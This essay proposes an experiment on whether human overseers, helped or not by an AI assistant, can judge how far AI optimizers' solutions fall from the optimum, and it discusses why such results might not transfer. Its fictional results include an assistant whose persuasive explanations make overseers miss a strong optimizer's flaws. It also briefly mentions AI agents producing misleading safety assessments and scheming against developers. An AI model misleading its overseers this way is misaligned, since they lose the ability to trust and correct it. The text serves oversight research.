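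Right-or-wrong scores can also rise with the AI system's strength when the overseer's judgment has not improved. An overseer who accepts every answer scores 75% with a system that is right 75% of the time and 95% with one that is right 95% of the time. An unchanging judgment is easier to recognize when overseers estimate the gap to the optimum instead. If an overseer always says that routes are 10% above the optimum, the estimate is on average 10 points too optimistic for a system whose routes average 20% above it, and 8 points too pessimistic for a stronger system whose routes average 2% above it.

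## A combined experiment, and whether its result would carry over

The experiment below combines a hidden certificate, AI optimizers of different strengths, and overseers with or without an assistant. It is a proposal, and its results are fictional.

### The design

1. Researchers collect small and large instances of several problems, such as truck routing and facility location. They write their own formal version of each problem and compute the certificate from it. The large instances either took a very long computation to solve or have an optimum that the researchers planted.
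2. A weak, a medium and a strong AI optimizer solve every instance. A program checks that each solution is feasible and calculates its cost.
3. Overseers see the instance, the solution and its cost, but not the certificate or the name of the optimizer. They give a median estimate of the gap and the probability that it exceeds 5%.
4. A random half of the overseers work alone, and the other half can question an AI assistant about the solution.
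5. Neither the overseers nor the assistant may run optimization software, and the researchers reveal no true gaps until the end.

The certificate replaces the experts in sandwiching, and the ban on software ensures that the experiment tests judgment rather than a solver. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a similar limit for language models, though they were solving problems rather than judging solutions. The models read 43 kinds of problem in everyday language and had to answer without writing code or calling a solver. The researchers scored the answers using a formal version of each problem that the models never saw. Real overseers usually have some software, so a later experiment could allow limited solver time and vary the limit.

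Stronger optimizers usually leave smaller gaps, so if overseers' errors change with the optimizer, the cause could be either its strength or the size of the gap. To separate the two, researchers can include solutions that the strong optimizer found in its first few seconds. Suppose one of these early routes and the weak optimizer's final route are both 10% above the optimum. If overseers consistently estimate the gap at 4% for such early routes and 9% for the weak optimizer's routes, something about the strong optimizer's work makes it look better than it is.

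### What the results could look like

The fictional results below give average gaps, with the signed error in percentage points in brackets:

| Optimizer | Instances | True gap | Estimate alone | Estimate with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 10% | 9% (−1) | 10% (0) |
| Medium | Small | 5% | 5% (0) | 5% (0) |
| Strong | Small | 1% | 2% (+1) | 1% (0) |
| Weak | Large | 18% | 13% (−5) | 15% (−3) |
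| Medium | Large | 12% | 6% (−6) | 8% (−4) |
| Strong | Large | 8% | 2% (−6) | 1% (−7) |

The overseers were nearly right on the small instances but too optimistic about all three optimizers on the large ones. This would count as systematic overestimation if sampling error couldn't explain it. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 40 independent estimates has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect an average error of 5 points. Estimates from the same person or of the same solution are not independent, so a real experiment would need more than 40.

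The last row is the most worrying. Overseers working alone noticed 13 points of the weak optimizer's 18-point gap but only 2 points of the strong optimizer's 8-point gap. On large instances, the assistant improved their estimates for the other two optimizers but made them worse for the strong one, perhaps because it explained the strong optimizer's solutions persuasively without finding their flaws.

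Most of an overseer's real decisions concern problems without a certificate, so such a result would matter mainly if it carried over to those problems. There are several reasons to doubt that it would.

### A correct certificate for the wrong problem

A certificate covers only the formal problem, which can differ from the intended one, as it did when language models added false bounds to their programs. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, describe another case, where a language model wrote a formal version of an aircraft assignment problem. Its version led to a solution with a gap of zero but contained only two of the four correct constraints. The model included the limits on available aircraft and the demand to meet, but left out the capacity constraint and the rule that each decision must be yes or no. It also added a rule against negative values, which Refai and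 Ahmed count as an error, although yes-or-no variables can't be negative anyway.

A gap of zero is possible because dropping a constraint produces a relaxation. If the relaxation's best solution obeys the missing constraint, it is also optimal for the full problem. Suppose an airport can handle 12 departures an hour and the cheapest plan needs only 9. A program that omits this limit will still find that plan. If demand grows and the cheapest plan needs 14, the same program will return a plan the airport can't carry out.

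This was a single example, and Refai and Ahmed found in their wider tests that including all the constraints was one of the main conditions for good results. But the example shows that an overseer could estimate the gap perfectly and still approve a program that will fail later.

Researchers can bring part of this problem into the experiment by giving overseers the original description in ordinary language and a solution from a program that omits one of the description's constraints. Because the researchers have the complete formal version, they can still tell whether the solution is feasible and how far it is from the optimum. This would test whether overseers notice that a written requirement was omitted, but not whether they notice a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

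### Artificial instances and real ones

Critics of the PEKO circuits argued that artificial instances can misrepresent real ones, and there is now similar evidence for AI solvers. In *FrontierCO*, a different benchmark from *FrontierOR*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 16 machine-learning solvers on eight problems, with instances from competitions and public libraries. Each problem has an easy set, which the best conventional programs can now handle, and a hard set of open or very demanding instances. The solvers had an hour per instance.

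LEHD, a neural network that builds tours, had an average gap of 0.72% in an earlier test on artificial instances. In *FrontierCO*, its gap was 10% on the easy instances and 77% on the hard ones. Feng and colleagues think a major reason is that developers usually train and test such networks on artificial instances of the same size. An overseer who relied on the earlier test and expected LEHD's tours to be within 1% of the optimum would have been about 9 percentage points too optimistic even on the easy set.

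The 77% may overstate how poor LEHD's tours on the hard instances typically were, because Feng and colleagues counted a missing or infeasible solution as a gap of 100%. LEHD returned nothing within the hour for the largest instance, which has 10 million cities. They divided the difference in length by the length of the longer tour, so a tour twice as long as the best known one has a gap of 50%. They measured gaps from the best known solutions, so the true gaps on open instances may be larger.

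The results for language models varied just as much. Feng and colleagues tested three systems in which a language model writes a program and improves it over many attempts. The systems' average gaps were 7 to 10% on the easy sets and 19 to 31% on the hard ones. One system beat the best conventional program on the hard truck-routing instances, but all three did far worse on tours, a closely related problem.

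These figures measure the solvers' gaps, not overseers' errors, but they are a strong reason to use realistic instances in the experiment. Many library instances have proven optima, but an AI system may have seen their solutions in training. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this risk by cutting small instances out of large ones, for example by picking 20 random points from a network of 200. Each small instance keeps some of the original structure, is probably new to the system and can be solved exactly.

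Researchers should also include problems that don't look like a map. Feng and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict which extra points belong in the network that links a given set of places with the lowest total weight. One model learned quickly because the weights followed distances on a map, but the other made no progress on instances where they didn't. Yadav and colleagues' experiment with scrambled maps suggested that people may have a similar weakness.

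### The same instance in different words

The wording of a problem can affect how well a language model solves it, even if the mathematics stays the same. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tested this on graph coloring, the traveling salesman problem and the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit). They wrote each instance in textbook language and in three everyday versions. In one everyday version of graph coloring, someone wants to hold as few birthday parties as possible without inviting both members of a former couple to the same one.

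They also wrote an inverted version in textbook language. For graph coloring, it asks that no two points *without* a link share a color. The researchers removed every link and linked every pair that had been separate, so the same coloring was still optimal. The table shows how often two models found an optimal solution:

| Model and method | Problem | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
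| GPT-4o, reasoning in words after one example | Graph coloring | 60% | 55% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, writing code for a solver | Traveling salesman | 86% | 49% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning in words | Graph coloring | 100% | 97% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning in words | Knapsack | 63% | 62% | 67% |

Careless reading explains only a small part of the drop. When GPT-4o reasoned in words and failed on an inverted problem, its answer would have been optimal for the textbook version only 10% of the time. Telling the models which textbook problem a task resembled usually didn't close the gap. DeepSeek-R1 often recognized the underlying problem, but in 93 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers read, it reached the limit on the length of its reasoning before it settled on an answer.

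Current models may be less sensitive to wording than the ones Duchnowski and colleagues tested. The instances were also small, with at most nine cities or points. The researchers didn't test people, and nobody had to judge a finished solution. They counted the optimal answers but didn't measure how far the others were from optimal.

Even so, an overseer's estimates might depend on wording too, and the experiment could measure this. Researchers can show the same solution to different overseers as a delivery route, a seating plan or a textbook exercise. The certificate applies to all three because the numbers are the same. If the average estimate is 4% for the delivery route and 9% for the seating plan, the difference must come from the presentation. A large effect would be a reason for caution in applying the results to problems described differently.

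### Instances that are easy to certify

Another worry is that researchers can prove an optimum only for instances that are unusually easy to judge. Every certified instance has a bound that somebody managed to make tight, and whatever makes that possible may also help an overseer. This worry applies to large instances as well as small ones. Researchers have proved a tour of 85,900 cities optimal, and they can plant an optimum in an instance of any size.

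Size does have a large effect on the solutions themselves. Jiang and colleagues gave language models three sizes of each problem. The results for one of the strongest models they tested, Qwen3-235B, were:

| Size | Feasible answers | Optimal answers | Typical gap of feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Medium | 88% | 55% | 10% |
| Large | 80% | 36% | 25% |

The last column converts the paper's logarithmic average into an ordinary percentage. Some reference solutions may be only near-optimal, so these gaps are approximate. They still suggest that the typical gap on small instances is a poor guide to the gap on large ones.

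Researchers can test for this by comparing instances of equal size that took different amounts of time to certify. If overseers are off by 2 points when the proof takes a minute and by 6 when it takes a week, they'll probably do even worse when no proof can be found. If their errors are unrelated to proof time, there is much less reason to worry. As a further check, researchers could keep the unsolved instances and use the range that their bounds allow.

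### Tasks without an exact objective

The hardest objection to answer is that the tasks people most want to oversee have no exact objective. Cotra had these "fuzzy" tasks in mind in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

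Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned about using AI agents to do research on AI safety. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A safety assessment should include a calibrated probability that the next AI system isn't scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. An overseer of routes also has to give a calibrated number, but no certificate could show what the right probability of scheming was.

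The best answer to this objection is that the experiment would be more informative if overseers did badly than if they did well. If they misjudge solutions when the rules, data and objective are all exact, there is little reason to trust them when none of these is exact. But they could do well here and still fail on less precisely defined tasks.

This argument is appealing, but it assumes that almost anyone who can judge fuzzy tasks can also judge exact ones. Suppose half of all overseers are reliable on some fuzzy task, and we give them a test with certified optima. The table shows how likely an overseer is to be reliable after passing or failing, under three different assumptions about the test:

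| What the test is like | Reliable overseers who pass | Unreliable overseers who pass | Chance of being reliable after a pass | Chance of being reliable after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for nearly all reliable overseers | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Mostly measures an unrelated skill | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hard even for reliable overseers | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

The argument holds in the first row, where a fail lowers the chance from 50% to 20% and a pass raises it only to 60%. In the second row, neither result is strong evidence. In the third, a pass is much stronger evidence than a fail, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

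The second row is a real possibility. An experienced editor may be very good at judging essays but unable to tell whether a tour of 50 cities is 5% or 15% too long. Her errors would come from the difficulty of adding up lengths by eye, which judging essays doesn't require. Other causes of error are more likely to carry over to essays and safety assessments. An overseer may take a large improvement as a sign that a solution is nearly optimal, trust a fluent explanation, or stop looking for flaws after a run of good results.

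The experiment should therefore test why overseers are too optimistic. A separate group could practice on 20 solutions and see the true gap after each one. If their optimism then disappears on new instances, they were probably unused to the scale. If it remains, or grows when they talk to a persuasive assistant, the cause is more likely to affect oversight of other tasks. Even then, only the pattern could carry over. Overseers might also become more optimistic about an essay after hearing the AI's explanation, but an error of six points has no meaning for an essay.

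Researchers could also move toward fuzzy tasks in steps. In one of Duchnowski and colleagues' everyday problems, a tourist with limited time in Paris wants to choose the most satisfying set of sights. The problem gives a number for the satisfaction from each sight, but Duchnowski and colleagues point out that real users often can't provide such numbers. Researchers could replace the numbers with a description of the tourist's tastes and keep the numbers to themselves. The task would then be vague for the overseer, but the researchers would still have a certified optimum. If the overseers' optimism persisted as the description became less exact, that would be some evidence that it also affects fuzzy tasks. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a real fuzzy task may have no hidden numbers.

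### Checks that need no optimum

When no optimum or useful bound is available, researchers can still show that some judgments are wrong by comparing them with each other, much as Li and Hai's tests compared two runs of a program. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used such comparisons to find mistakes in AI models, although a failed check doesn't show which of the answers is wrong.

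They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating of a position without pawns or castling. Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Another check used the program's recommended moves, since playing the best move should hardly change the rating. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated a player's chance of winning at 68%, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move it had recommended.

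Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also wrote a program that looked for positions with inconsistent ratings, and it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. They warn that a model can pass every check and still be wrong.

Later work on another chess program, Stockfish, suggests that some inconsistencies matter less than they seem to. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated a study that had found many violations when Stockfish looked only five moves ahead. They reproduced its result under the same conditions, but found far fewer violations with positions from real games and a search ten moves deep. For each of 200 realistic positions, they found a search depth beyond which the violations disappeared. The main cause of the violations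 was that Stockfish considers moves in an order that depends on where the pieces stand, so reflecting the board changes that order. They call this a feature, not a bug. Two conflicting ratings of equivalent positions can't both be right, but the conflict may only mean that the search stopped too early.

Language models are much less consistent at chess. In *Beyond Accuracy*, which shares its short title with the study of model judgments in the previous section, Hu, Cao and colleagues asked six models to rate 500 pawnless positions before and after the board was rotated 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. On four other tests, the models ranked in the same order by consistency as by accuracy, except that the top two swapped places.

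If consistency reliably went with accuracy, it could partly replace a certificate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested this on forecasts of real events whose outcomes were later known. The relationship depended heavily on the check. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the rule for combining conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the forecasters' errors. But when the check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, violations on questions from news articles had a correlation of −0.36 with errors, so the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

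Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering "50%" to everything.

Similar checks would work for estimates of the gap:

- Rotating a map or changing minutes to seconds should not change the estimate.
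- If one route for an instance is 3% longer than another, the two estimates must fit that difference. An overseer who puts the shorter route at 5% has to put the longer one at about 8%, because 1.05 × 1.03 = 1.08.
- Removing a constraint produces a relaxation, so the estimated gap of an unchanged solution should not fall.

Researchers could first use these checks on certified instances to see whether inconsistent overseers also make larger errors. If they do, the same checks would help identify unreliable overseers on instances without a certificate.

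But the checks can miss the kind of error that the experiment is meant to find. Suppose the shortest route is 100 km and an overseer is convinced that it is 105 km. She will estimate that a 110 km route is 4.8% above the optimum, when it is actually 10% above, and that a 113.3 km route is 7.9% above, when it is actually 13.3% above. Her estimates are consistent with each other and pass all three checks, because they all rest on the same wrong belief. Finding a route shorter than 105 km would prove her wrong, but an overseer most needs correction when nobody has found such a route.
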